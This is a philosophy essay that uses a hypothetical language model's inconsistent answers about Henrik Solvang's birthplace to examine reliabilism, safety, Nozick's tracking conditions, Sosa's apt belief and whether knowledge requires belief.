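Suppose the Solvang model does believe that he came from Ribe, at least in the conversations where it says so. The belief is true, but a lucky guess can be true as well. Since the 1960s, many philosophers have held that knowledge differs from lucky guessing because it is reliable, meaning that believing something is dependably linked to being right about it. Such accounts seem well suited to language models, because a tester can count right and wrong answers without first finding out whether the model has experiences or can give reasons, though it is hard to decide which answers to count.

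### Goldman's process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) set out to explain why people regard some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. He wanted an explanation that used only terms such as "believes", "causes" and "is true". He therefore could not define a justified belief as one held on good grounds, because "good grounds" already expresses the kind of judgment he wanted to explain. He left open whether a person with a justified belief can say what justifies it, or even knows that it is justified.

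Goldman argued that justification depends on what causes a belief. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth, which could not have been false, so his belief is bound to be right. But nobody would call it justified if he reached it through utterly confused reasoning. Guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalization often produce false beliefs, and people regard beliefs formed in these ways as unjustified, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs, a view now known as process reliabilism.

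He left the required share of true beliefs vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it must be well above 50 percent but need not be 100. If a process starts from other beliefs, as reasoning does, those beliefs must be justified too. A model that invents a fact while thinking and then reasons correctly from it to "Ribe" would not have a justified belief, even though its answer is true.

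Goldman treated justification as necessary for knowledge, but it is not sufficient. John was using his eyesight, which is usually reliable, when he mistook a dog for a sheep in a field that did contain a sheep. Most people would still deny that he knew there was a sheep in the field.

### An argument against knowledge

A reliabilist might argue as follows that the Solvang model does not know where he was born, even when it gives the right town:

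1. A belief is knowledge only if a reliable process produced it.
2. The process that matters here is answering the question about Solvang's birthplace in any ordinary phrasing.
3. That process gives the right answer six times in ten.
4. A process that is right six times in ten is not reliable.

Some critics of reliabilism accept that knowledge requires a reliable process. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, denies that reliability is enough for the best kind of knowledge but agrees that it is necessary. A well-known objection to reliabilism is a problem for Goldman's account of justification, but not for the claim that knowledge needs a reliable process. In it, a demon deceives people with perfect illusions of ordinary objects. Their perception is unreliable, yet they seem as justified as anyone else in trusting it. Because their beliefs about those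 objects are false, they would not be knowledge whether or not knowledge requires reliability.

The figure of six in ten is less certain. Goldman measures reliability by the share of a process's beliefs that are true, and "I don't know" expresses no belief about the town. The model named a town eight times and was right six times, so the figure should be 75 percent.

Even that figure gives rare phrasings the same weight as common ones. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, adopt William Alston's definition, on which a type of process is reliable if it would yield mostly truths across a wide range of typical situations. Suppose nine users in ten choose one of the six good phrasings and the rest are spread evenly over the other four. The model then gives 90 percent of users the right town and 5 percent the wrong one, so about 95 percent of the towns it names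 are right. The model has not changed, but its process now counts as fairly reliable rather than doubtful because of how people tend to ask. Alston's definition likewise makes the reliability of eyesight depend on the situations in which people typically use their eyes.

### Which process to count

The most disputed step is the claim that the relevant process is answering the question in any ordinary phrasing. Conee and Feldman illustrate the difficulty with Smith, who sees a maple through her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. She plainly knows this. But the events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and hers belongs to countless types. It is a case of seeing, which is fairly reliable, and of recognizing a maple by its look, which is more reliable. Because a window is a solid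 obstruction, it is also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable. Reliabilists must say which type counts before their theory can determine whether Smith's belief is justified, a difficulty known as the generality problem.

The Solvang model raises the same problem. Suppose the tester uses the ten wordings to ask about 200 other equally obscure Danes, and the model names a town every time and is right 65 percent of the time.

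| Type of process | Share of named towns that are right |
|---|---|
| Answering "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?" | 100% |
| Answering "Henrik Solvang's town of birth is what?" | 0% |
| Answering the question about Solvang in any of the ten wordings | 75% |
| Answering any of the ten questions about an obscure Dane | 65% |

When the model answers "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?", the process it uses belongs to three of these types, which have success rates of 100, 75 and 65 percent.

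The rates for single wordings are 0 or 100 percent only because the tester uses deterministic decoding. The lukewarm model, whose probability for "Ribe" is 0.6 under every wording, would become less reliable if a user turned on random sampling, even with the same weights. A reliabilist can accept this, since people also become less reliable when they hurry. But the process then includes how the program chooses tokens as well as the network's calculations.

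Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must follow a general principle instead of choosing a type separately for each case, give plausible verdicts on justification, and keep to the spirit of reliabilism. Dividing all processes into "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence" would give sensible verdicts but fail the third requirement, because the verdicts would depend on the quality of the evidence, not the reliability of the process. The argument against the Solvang model needs a principle that selects "any ordinary phrasing", while anyone who rejects that argument needs one that selects a narrower type.

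### The exact wording

The narrowest option is to count only runs with exactly the same causes. This has some appeal for language models, because greedy decoding can repeat the same calculation each time. Alston suggested something similar for people.

Conee and Feldman object that a type this narrow leads to only one belief, so it is often guaranteed to be perfectly reliable if that belief is true. In their example, Smith and Jones both notice the same number of tiny notches around the edge of a leaf, a number found only on elms. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones divides this number by six, his "tree number", gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he has decided that nine is the magic number for elms. Only an elm would have led either of them to this belief by the same steps, so both processes count as completely reliable. But Jones's belief is a superstition that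 happens to be right, and reliabilists are supposed to distinguish it from Smith's.

A model could be in Jones's position. Suppose it learned nothing about Henrik Solvang but names Ribe as the birthplace of every Danish engineer whose surname begins with "S". It would answer "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?" correctly every time. If the exact wording defines the process, every true answer that a model can repeat is justified, including its lucky guesses. The Solvang model's perfect score under this phrasing is therefore no evidence that it knows the fact.

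### Types that psychology or engineering might supply

Alston also hoped that psychology would identify one type as the real one. He thought each belief comes from a particular function that takes certain features of experience as input and gives beliefs as output. Conee and Feldman reply that many functions are equally real. A pot of water boiling at sea level is equally an instance of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling at any pressure, and of a liquid boiling.

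According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Lyons has developed this approach most fully. For Lyons, the relevant type is the complete procedure by which a mind processes the information, plus the values of any psychological variables that affect the procedure in a lawlike way. Lighting is one such variable for vision because it affects how fast and how accurately people see. Smith's process would be something like recognizing objects from a certain kind of image, in a certain light, with her attention spread in a certain way.

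On this view, the verdict on the Solvang model depends on whether wording affects its recall as lighting affects vision. Its overall rate of 65 percent for the 200 other Danes is compatible with either answer. The model might be right about 95 percent of them under the six wordings that work for Solvang and only about 20 percent under the other four. In that case, wording is a variable that affects the process, "Ribe" comes from a type of process that is right 95 percent of the time, and the argument against knowledge fails for those six wordings. Alternatively, the model might be right about 65 percent of them under every wording but fail on different people each time. Then no law connects wording with success, so all the wordings belong to the same type of process, and "Ribe" comes from a process that is wrong about a third of the time.

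Evidence from real models is mixed. Heinzerling and Inui found that recall fell with distance from the memorized sentence, which looks like a lawlike effect, but Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall difference between close and conversational wordings. So where a model's answers do depend on which ordinary wording is used, the failures may often be peculiar to particular facts, as in the version with 65 percent accuracy under every wording. Contorted wordings, by contrast, reduce accuracy on many facts at once.

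James Beebe proposes another method, which starts with the broadest class of uses of the same procedure and divides it wherever a division would change the success rate. When no further division would make a difference, the method uses the class that contains the belief. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that this either fails to pick out one type or makes reliability the same as truth. A language model with greedy decoding is a very clear case of the second outcome, because every combination of person and wording is always right or always wrong. Dividing the class can therefore keep changing the success rate until only successes or only failures remain. Lyons's version partly avoids this, because "being a question about Solvang" is not a general variable in the way that lighting is.

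### Everyday types, context and a shared problem

Olsson proposes asking how ordinary people sort the processes that form beliefs. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, people naming an object mostly chose a word of medium generality, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". In one study, at least 530 of 540 replies used the same middle-level word for the object. Martin Jönsson later showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that viewers largely agreed on which verb described how a character had reached a conclusion. The viewers' estimates of how reliable these processes were correlated with their judgments about whether the characters' beliefs were justified.

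If asked how the Solvang model got its answer, someone might say that it remembered the town from its training. Few people would describe the process as "remembering in response to a question containing 'born'", so this approach favors a broad type. But Conee and Feldman object that everyday types group together beliefs that differ in justification. A hasty glance is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. "Remembering from training" similarly covers both the capital of France, which a model may name under every wording, and Solvang's birthplace, so it would wrongly give the two answers the same status.

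Mark Heller thinks that the speaker's context selects the relevant type of process. Conee and Feldman agree that this sometimes happens. A man says he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, it is clear which type he means. A tester who has been comparing wordings also has particular types in mind, so she could truthfully say that the model knows the town when she uses "born" but not when she uses "birth". Most users have no type in mind. They may also be wrong about the process, as when someone assumes that a model looked up an answer on the web. In Conee and Feldman's parallel case, Jones says that Smith can't know what bird she glimpsed in poor light, unaware that she recognized its song. They argue that the process Smith used is what matters, not the one Jones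 imagines.

Other reliabilists reply that their opponents face the same problem. If justification depends on evidence, for example, a philosopher still has to say which evidence a belief is based on, and Juan Comesaña argues that this is just as hard as choosing a type. For the Solvang model, the philosopher would have to say whether the answer "Ribe" is based on the few documents that mention him or on a loose association between Danes and Danish towns.

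Goldman's more recent reply uses the example of a basketball player who makes over 80 percent of her shots with roughly the same technique. A friend who watches her can conclude that her technique is reliable without describing it exactly. This works well when the technique stays much the same. But a user who has watched the Solvang model answer "born" questions would call it reliable, and one who has watched it answer "birth" questions would not, so observers of this model need to know whether they are watching one technique or two.

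Conee and Feldman call the prospects for any solution "worse than bleak". That seems too pessimistic for language models, because testers can find out which features of a question affect success across many facts. They can use the results to work out what follows from Lyons's rule, though not whether the rule is right. The argument that a model lacks knowledge is strongest when its failures under ordinary wordings vary unpredictably from one fact to another.

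### Safety

Anti-luck versions of reliabilism focus on whether a particular belief could easily have been wrong. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, they concern the single process behind that belief, whereas process reliabilism concerns a type of process.

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended different forms of the safety condition, which requires that if someone were to believe a claim, it would be true, considering only situations that could easily have arisen. Read literally, the condition is too easy to meet when the fact itself is very stable. Solvang's birthplace could not easily change between one question and the next, so any belief that he came from Ribe would pass, even a guess. Nelson's mathematical belief would pass for a similar reason. Defenders of safety therefore also count false answers that the same method could easily have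 produced. On this version, the model's belief about Solvang is safe only if the model could not easily have come to believe that he was from another town, such as Kolding.

Philosophers often discuss such cases through an example that Goldman published in 1976. Henry is driving through countryside where, unknown to him, most of the apparent barns are painted fronts. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. His eyes are working well and his belief is true, but he could easily have looked at a front and mistaken it for a barn. Many philosophers conclude that he doesn't know it is a barn, though others disagree.

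The Solvang model seems to be in a similar position when it answers "Ribe" to "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?" The user could easily have typed "In what town did Henrik Solvang's birth take place?" and received "Kolding". If the model uses the same method for both questions, its belief that he was born in Ribe is unsafe.

A defender can say that the model uses a different method when the wording changes, which raises the generality problem again. If the exact wording defines the method, the greedy answer could hardly have been anything but "Ribe", but the model that guesses from surnames would then be equally safe. Some variations in wording are too remote to matter on any reasonable view. Few users would happen to use the contorted paraphrases in Yu and colleagues' tests, so GPT-5's errors on them are weak evidence that its beliefs are unsafe in ordinary use. The wrong answers to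 plain questions, such as where Solvang's birth took place, are much stronger evidence.

Abstentions do not affect safety in the way wrong answers do. If Henry sees a shape in the fog and says he can't tell what it is, he has not come close to forming a false belief. A model that named Ribe under six phrasings and said "I don't know" under the other four could have a safe belief, even though it gave the right answer no more often than the Solvang model.

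Abstaining makes a model's answers safe only if the model abstains in the cases where it would otherwise have been wrong. Llama-3.1 8B abstained on nearly all the SimpleQA questions, but was still right on only about a fifth of those it answered.

### Nozick's tracking conditions

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows a claim if her belief follows the truth across slightly different situations. He set four conditions:

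1. The claim is true.
2. She believes it.
3. If it were not true, she would not believe it.
4. If it were true, she would believe it.

Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. Adherence is harder to meet than it looks, because it covers nearby situations where the claim is still true but other things differ.

Nozick added that these tests must hold fixed the method by which a person formed the belief. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was fine to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them. She still knows that he is well, because she could have seen by looking at him if he were not.

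To apply sensitivity to the Solvang model, we imagine that Henrik Solvang was born in Kolding instead. The documents about him would probably have said so, and training on them would have given the model different weights. If the model had learned his birthplace from those documents, it would now answer "Kolding" to "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?" The model that guesses from surnames would still answer "Ribe". Sensitivity therefore distinguishes learning from luck, which the success rate of an exact wording could not do. Researchers could test for sensitivity on a small scale by training two copies of a model on texts that differ only in Solvang's birthplace and asking both the same question. The four failures under other phrasings do not directly affect this test.

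Sosa showed that sensitivity can also rule out too much. A man drops a bag of rubbish down a chute in his apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. If it had got stuck, he would still have believed this, yet he seems to know that it will soon be there. His belief is safe, because bags hardly ever get stuck.

A model that abstains under some phrasings may fail the adherence condition. Nozick discussed an example from Gilbert Harman in which a dictator dies, and the newspapers report it in their first editions and then falsely deny it. People who read the denials either believe them or no longer know what to think. One man misses all the denials and continues to believe that the dictator is dead. Nozick denied that he knows this, because he would have lost the belief if he had read the denials, as everyone else did. It makes no difference whether he would have believed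 them or suspended judgment, since either way he would have stopped believing the truth.

Two variants of the Solvang model make the effect of abstentions easier to see. Like the original, both answer "Ribe" under six phrasings. Under the other four, the cautious variant abstains and the mistaken variant answers "Kolding". The table is based on the assumptions that the ten phrasings are equally ordinary, that one method produces all the answers, and that each reply is a sign of what the model believes.

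| Model | Share of named towns that are right | Could easily have had a false belief | Could easily have failed to believe in Ribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 6 right, 4 abstentions | 100% | No | Yes |
| Solvang: 6 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken: 6 right, 4 wrong | 60% | Yes | Yes |

The cautious model does well on process reliabilism and safety but fails Nozick's adherence condition. The other two fail both safety and adherence. A test that counts only correct answers would give all three the same score.

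The cautious model might still meet Nozick's condition if it keeps its belief even when it answers "I don't know". Representationalists can hold that the belief persists in such cases, but dispositionalists would doubt it.

Neither safety nor adherence gives the right result in every case of failed recall. A strict adherence condition would deny knowledge to many people who need a prompt for a word on the tip of their tongue, assuming they temporarily lose the belief. But safety alone would count a model as knowing the answer if it named Ribe under one ordinary phrasing in a thousand and abstained under all the others. Few people would say such a model knew the town in any useful sense, though they might agree its one answer was no accident.

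### Skill and suitable conditions

Sosa later explained knowledge as a kind of skilled success. An archer's shot can be skillful and hit the target without hitting it because of her skill. For example, one gust of wind might blow a well-aimed arrow off course and another blow it back. Sosa calls a shot apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and he considers apt belief a basic kind of knowledge.

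A person can have a competence and still fail in some conditions. Sosa distinguishes a person's skill from the condition she is in and her surroundings. A good driver still has her skill when she is asleep, though she can't use it then, and she may skid on an icy road even when she is wide awake. The skid does not show that she drove badly on dry roads.

The six correct answers can still come from a real competence if the four failed phrasings are unsuitable conditions for testing it, as icy roads are for testing a driver. But if the four are ordinary phrasings, the model is like a driver who leaves the road whenever it bends to the left. People would not call her competent, because left-hand bends are a normal part of driving.

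Which conditions count as suitable for a skill depends on what the skill is for. People put questions to question-answering programs in whatever wording occurs to them, so handling ordinary changes of wording is part of the task. "Henrik Solvang's town of birth is what?" is awkward enough that a wrong answer might be excusable. "In what town did Henrik Solvang's birth take place?" is formal but perfectly clear, so it is a fair test. A paraphrase with a double negative and archaic vocabulary is closer to an unfair test.

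A defender could say the model has a narrower competence, such as recalling birthplaces when a question contains "born". People do have narrow skills, and a pianist who can play a piece only from the beginning can still play it. But the claim needs support from the model's answers about other people. If the model answers "born" questions correctly about most people as obscure as Solvang, it has a narrow skill, and its answer "Ribe" may come from that skill. If it succeeds with "born" for Solvang but with "birth" for someone else, it has no general skill that would explain its correct answers.

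On Sosa's account, a belief can be knowledge even if it is not safe. If an archer hits the target just before a gust that would have ruined her shot, she could easily have missed, but her success is still due to her skill. Sosa allowed that a person in Henry's position can likewise have the basic kind of knowledge, because Henry used good eyesight to recognize a real barn. If the Solvang model has the narrow skill, its answer to a "born" question could also be knowledge of this kind, despite the nearby wrong answers. Sosa reserved a higher kind, reflective knowledge, for someone who also has a proper grasp of her own reliability. The Solvang model shows no sign of this grasp, since it answers "Kolding" without indicating that another wording would have produced "Ribe".

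### Reliable answers without reasons

Hila applies Sosa's distinction to language models in general. He grants them something like animal knowledge, Sosa's term for the basic kind, because they can generalize from data and reliably pass on information. He denies that they have reflective knowledge, which requires access to the reasons that make a belief well founded. A person can accept that transfinite numbers exist because mathematicians have proved it, but in Hila's view she can justify the claim herself only if she understands the proof. A model can reproduce the proof, but on his account it has no access to what makes the proof a good reason to accept the conclusion.

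An older example supports the idea that reliability alone is not enough for knowledge. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think that he has this power or that such a power is possible. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Process reliabilism seems to imply that his belief is justified, but BonJour thought it clearly was not. A model that always answered "Ribe" would resemble Norman if it had no indication of where the answer came from or how far to trust it.

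Lyons replies that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and inborn constraints. Readers of BonJour's story tend to assume that Norman acquired his power suddenly, perhaps in an accident. A model's recall comes from training on a great deal of text within a structure its designers fixed beforehand, so in this respect it is closer to perception than to Norman's power. Whether a designed structure can serve as inborn constraints is debatable.

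Hila's claim that models transmit information reliably depends, as Goldman's theory does, on which process we choose to assess. He holds that a model performs only as well as its data and reproduces errors when the data are bad. But the Solvang model gives a false answer even though the documents about Solvang are correct, so good training text is not enough to make its output reliable. Hila notes that models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, and accepts that this limits how well they transmit truth. But his general verdict does not settle whether a particular answer comes from a reliable process.

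The denial of reflective knowledge may also be too sweeping. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* reported that models tended to retract answers that they internally represented as incorrect. Such a representation is far from an understanding of the reasons for an answer, but it gives a model some information about whether to trust its own output. People often have little more than that for isolated facts. A historian may be sure that Solvang came from Ribe long after forgetting where she read it. Hila allows for this by accepting that people rely on others for most of their beliefs, provided they keep assessing how reliable their sources are. The historian can say that parish registers are usually right about births, and she can check one. The Solvang model would need some comparable way to assess its own recall.

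Repeating a question in the same wording would not help a model check its own reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case by Jonathan Vogel, in which a driver named Roxanne decides that her fuel gauge is accurate by comparing its readings with her beliefs about the tank, which all come from the gauge. Some philosophers say her mistake is that this check could never have counted against the gauge. With greedy decoding, repeating the question has the same defect, because the second answer always matches the first.

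Asking the question in several wordings is a better check because it could produce evidence against an answer. In the Solvang case, it would reveal the conflict and favor Ribe by six answers to two. Goldman suggested that a belief loses its justification if the believer has another reliable process available that would have led her to give the belief up. On that view, a vote across wordings could remove the justification for "Kolding" but not for "Ribe", but only if voting is itself reliable. Voting does not always improve accuracy, since taking the most common grade across paraphrases hardly changed GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA.

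The person who reads "Ribe" on the screen also forms a belief, and whether it counts as knowledge may depend on the model. Sanford Goldberg argues that when an informant's belief falls just short of being justified, a listener who accepts it does not gain knowledge, even if she handles the information perfectly well. If the same holds for programs, a user can't turn an unreliable answer into knowledge by reading it carefully. She could come to know the answer by checking the parish register, but that is a separate process with its own reliability.

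Something can be reliable without having a mind. David Armstrong, an early reliabilist, compared a belief that amounts to knowledge with a thermometer that reliably shows the temperature, but nobody thinks a thermometer knows how warm it is. Goldman, Nozick and Sosa all treat knowledge as a kind of belief, so on their accounts even a model that named Ribe however the question was worded would know the answer only if it also believed it.

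## Whether knowledge requires belief

Most philosophers assume, as Goldman, Nozick and Sosa do, that anyone who knows a claim also believes it. If that assumption is wrong, the Solvang model might know where he was born even though its dispositions are too patchy to count as belief, and deciding what it believes would not settle what it knows.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, point out that philosophers seldom argue for the assumption that knowledge requires belief, which they call the entailment thesis. Its defenders usually treat it as obvious and wait for a counterexample. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, give a short argument for it. They argue that someone who knows a truth deserves credit because her mind fits the world, and that if she doesn't believe that truth, her mind seems not to fit the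 world in that respect.

### Jean and the history quiz

The best-known counterexample to the view that knowledge requires belief comes from a 1966 paper by the philosopher Colin Radford. Jean is certain that he knows no English history. When someone quizzes him, he gets some answers right and others wrong. He correctly says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he feels that he is guessing. He is actually recalling the date from lessons he has forgotten. Surprised at how many answers were right, he concludes that he does know some English history.

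Radford's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Jean gave the right date because he had once learned it, not by luck.
2. Someone who gives a right answer because he once learned it remembers it, and so knows it.
3. Jean was sure that he knew no English history and took his answer for a guess.
4. Someone who takes his answer for a guess does not believe it.
5. Jean therefore knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it.

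The Solvang model resembles Jean in some ways but not in others.

| Point of comparison | Jean | Solvang model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right answer | Lessons he has forgotten | Documents in its training text |
| Errors | About other dates | About the same fact, in other wordings |
| Attitude to the right answer | Takes it for a guess | Gives it without hedging |
| Rival answer to the same question | None | "Kolding", under two wordings |

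The case for saying that Jean knows the date carries over fairly well to the model. In a later paper, which Rose and Schaffer quote, Radford explained that Jean counts as remembering if he can answer correctly and does so because of earlier learning rather than luck. This allows for some failures, so the model could remember "Ribe" despite its four failures. It would not remember the town if it had only guessed from the surname.

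The argument that Jean lacks belief rests on his doubt, so it does not apply to the model, which shows no doubt when it answers "Ribe". The case for saying that the model believes the fact is weak because its answer changes with the wording. Nothing in Radford's story suggests that Jean's answer would change in this way. If the questioner had rephrased the question a minute later and Jean had answered 1588, it would be much less natural to say that he had known the date all along.

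### Armstrong's reply

Most of Radford's critics accepted that Jean doesn't believe the date and concluded that he doesn't know it. A reliabilist might add that Jean's memory for English history is a poor source of knowledge because it gives him a mixture of right and wrong answers. David Armstrong, who compared knowledge to a reliable thermometer, thought that Jean both knows and believes the date.

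As Rose and Schaffer report, Armstrong suggested in 1969 that someone like Jean may believe both that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that she did not. People notice the second belief and wrongly infer that he lacks the first. Jean could easily have the second belief, because someone who thinks he is picking one year out of a hundred will expect any particular pick to be wrong.

The suggestion suits the Solvang model even better, because that model gives a rival answer. It might believe both that he came from Ribe and that he came from Kolding, and know only the first, since the second is false. But Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, thinks that ascribing both a belief and its opposite, without qualification, "invites only confusion". He would instead describe the respects in which someone acts as though each claim were true, and that description already covers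 everything the two beliefs were meant to explain.

Armstrong also held that Jean's case is too unclear to test a theory of knowledge. He argued that philosophers should build their theory on clearer cases and then see what it implies about Jean. Radford replied in 1988 that perhaps the case is clear. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel answer that even an unclear case can be evidence. If one theory predicts that a case like Jean's will be a clear case of knowledge but an unclear case of belief, and another theory does not, finding such a case supports the first theory.

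### Asking people on a campus

Radford suspected that philosophers rejected his verdict because their training had given them too few kinds of example. If so, people without that training should be more willing to say that someone knows something without believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this on passersby at the University of Wisconsin at Madison. Each person read one of five stories and answered one question, either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

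The first story is an updated version of Radford's. Kate has studied for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. When the teacher announces that one minute remains, she panics, can't recall the date and writes "1603", thinking that she is guessing.

| Story | Knows (%) | Believes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kate panics and writes the right date | 87 | 37 |
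| Ben, absorbed in music, drives toward a bridge that he has read is closed | 67 | 50 |
| Juliet has good evidence that student athletes are as capable as others, but treats them as less intelligent | 63 | 23 |
| Jamie, who has just watched a film about aliens hatching in faucets, shouts when a friend turns on the tap | 83 | 30 |
| Tim dismisses overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair | 87 | 67 |

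Overall, 77 percent ascribed knowledge and 41 percent ascribed belief. The difference was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie taken separately, but not for Ben or Tim.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested whether people denied that Kate believed the date only because "knows" seemed the better word. In another version of the story, she wrote the wrong year, 1613, so nobody could say she knew it. Only 27 percent said she believed it, which counts against this explanation. The researchers also asked 40 other people whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and 21 said yes.

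### Belief hidden by panic

Rose and Schaffer agree that Kate knows the date but argue that she believes it too. They distinguish occurrent belief, a thought that someone consciously endorses at the time, from dispositional belief, which is information available to the mind for endorsement. Knowledge can't require occurrent belief, because people know that 7 + 5 = 12 even while asleep. In Rose and Schaffer's view, Kate lacks only the occurrent belief. Her panic masks the dispositional one, much as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking when something hits it.

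They first strengthened the result they wanted to explain by asking each participant both questions about Kate. Just over half said that she knew the date but did not believe it. They then tried three ways of directing participants toward dispositional belief. In one, they explained in the question that Kate could believe the date by holding the information in her mind even if she couldn't access it. In another, they added Dave to the story, a classmate who had studied with Kate and slept through the exam, and first asked participants whether he believed the date while asleep (83 percent said yes). In the third, they asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" it.

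| Question about Kate's belief | Also ascribed belief, among those who ascribed knowledge (%) |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 36 |
| With the explanation of "believe" | 76 |
| After the question about Dave | 72 |
| "Disposed to believe" | 69 |

The explanation and a sleeping friend had similar effects on judgments about Jamie (78 and 69 percent). In each of the revised studies, about a fifth of all participants still ascribed knowledge without belief, which Rose and Schaffer suspect is mostly noise.

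The version with the explanation is the weakest evidence, because the explanation practically states that stored information counts as belief. Rose and Schaffer take this worry seriously, so they also used Dave's story, in which the question about Kate used the ordinary word "believe" with no explanation.

They treat Juliet differently because she seems to have two lasting attitudes in conflict, not one that panic has hidden for a moment. They suspected that disapproval of her prejudice made people more willing to say that she knew better. In a morally neutral replacement story, an absentminded professor thinks it is Saturday but goes through her Wednesday routine. The most common response, from 37 percent, was that she neither knew nor believed the claim in question. However, Juliet's considered opinion is true and the professor's is false, so comparing the two stories doesn't isolate the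 effect of disapproval.

If dispositional belief is just available information, the Solvang model may have it too, provided its weights store "Ribe" and the wording only masks it. But Kate's panic is separate from the exam question and it passes, and Rose and Schaffer expect her to recall the date easily, perhaps later the same day. The wording is part of the question, and with deterministic decoding the model will answer "Kolding" to the seventh phrasing however long the tester waits. So it is hard to say whether that phrasing masks a disposition to answer "Ribe" or shows that the disposition never covered such questions.

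### What ordinary usage can settle

The surveys are good evidence that the entailment thesis is not obvious to everyone who speaks English. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* reports four more studies and also concludes that the thesis does not deserve its default status. Literature has examples too, such as a 1918 play by Eugene O'Neill in which a son says that his father knows his ship sank three years earlier but won't believe it.

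How people use "know" can't show that the thesis is false. People also say that medieval scholars "knew" the earth was flat, yet few philosophers conclude that someone can know a falsehood. Philosophers may also mean something different by the word. According to a forum post, *what believing usually is*, people ordinarily use "believe" for what someone sincerely endorses and "know" for the information she has. That would explain the verdict on Tim, who has plenty of information about the affair but refuses to endorse what it shows.

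The survey answers depended on wording. In one group, 37 percent said that Kate "believed" Elizabeth died in 1603, while 77 percent of another group said that she "thought" so. Philosophers often treat the two words as equivalent, but Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people took "thought" to mean "guessed". When Mark Phelan repeated the study, 50 percent said that she "thought" so.

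None of these participants judged a language model. The stories gave familiar reasons for a person's lapse, such as panic, distraction or fear, which may have made it easier for participants to say that the character knew all along. People have no comparable everyday explanation for a model that outputs "Ribe" when the question contains "born" and "Kolding" when it contains "birth".

### Knowledge as a capacity

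Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain their results with a distinction from Gilbert Ryle, who called "know" a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. To know something is to be able to get it right, whereas to believe it is to tend to act and think in certain ways, rightly or wrongly. They conclude that someone could have the capacity without the tendency, though Ryle did not explicitly say so. Ben, for example, can recall that the bridge is closed, but he tends to forget it. As Schwitzgebel notes, Ben could naturally say afterward both that he knew the bridge was closed and that he forgot.

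Schwitzgebel compares this with juggling. He knows how to juggle six balls if he can do it, even if he usually drops them. Perhaps he also knows that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, even if he usually stumbles when he tries to recall the name.

Rose and Schaffer object that this account seems to predict a gap between knowledge and belief in all five stories, while only three gaps were statistically significant. But the stories about Ben and Tim produced gaps of 17 and 20 points, and a survey with thirty people answering each question could easily miss a real gap of that size.

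The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to, because what Rose and Schaffer call dispositional belief is much like what Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel call a capacity. Both sides agree that Kate has it, but they differ over whether having it is enough for belief. Knowledge plausibly requires belief if "belief" means available information. But if it means a broad and fairly consistent pattern of response, Kate seems to know the date without clearly believing it.

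On the capacity account, the Solvang model could know that Solvang came from Ribe while being only an in-between believer. Its "Kolding" replies would not rule out knowledge, because someone who can get a thing right may still sometimes get it wrong. But for the model to know, its answer "Ribe" would have to come from what it learned about Solvang, as Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel assume that Kate's answer came from her earlier studying.

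But a capacity can be too narrow to count as knowledge. Suppose another model always correctly answers "Ribe" when asked "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?" but answers "Kolding" under the other nine phrasings. It may have learned the correct answer from accurate documents. The juggling example gives little support for the claim that this model knows the answer. Juggling six balls is hard, so frequent failure is compatible with real skill, but the other nine questions are not noticeably harder than the one the model answers correctly.

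A closer comparison is a child who has learned to say "1603" whenever she hears a certain string of sounds in a language she doesn't speak. The sounds mean "When did Elizabeth die?" She always replies correctly, and she learned the reply from someone who knew the date, but she doesn't know when Elizabeth died. She can't use the number to work out how long ago that was, or give it when someone asks in her own language. Joseph Margolis, another philosopher who separated knowledge from belief, described knowledge as a capacity to provide "the right information in the right way", which the child lacks because she can provide only a sound.

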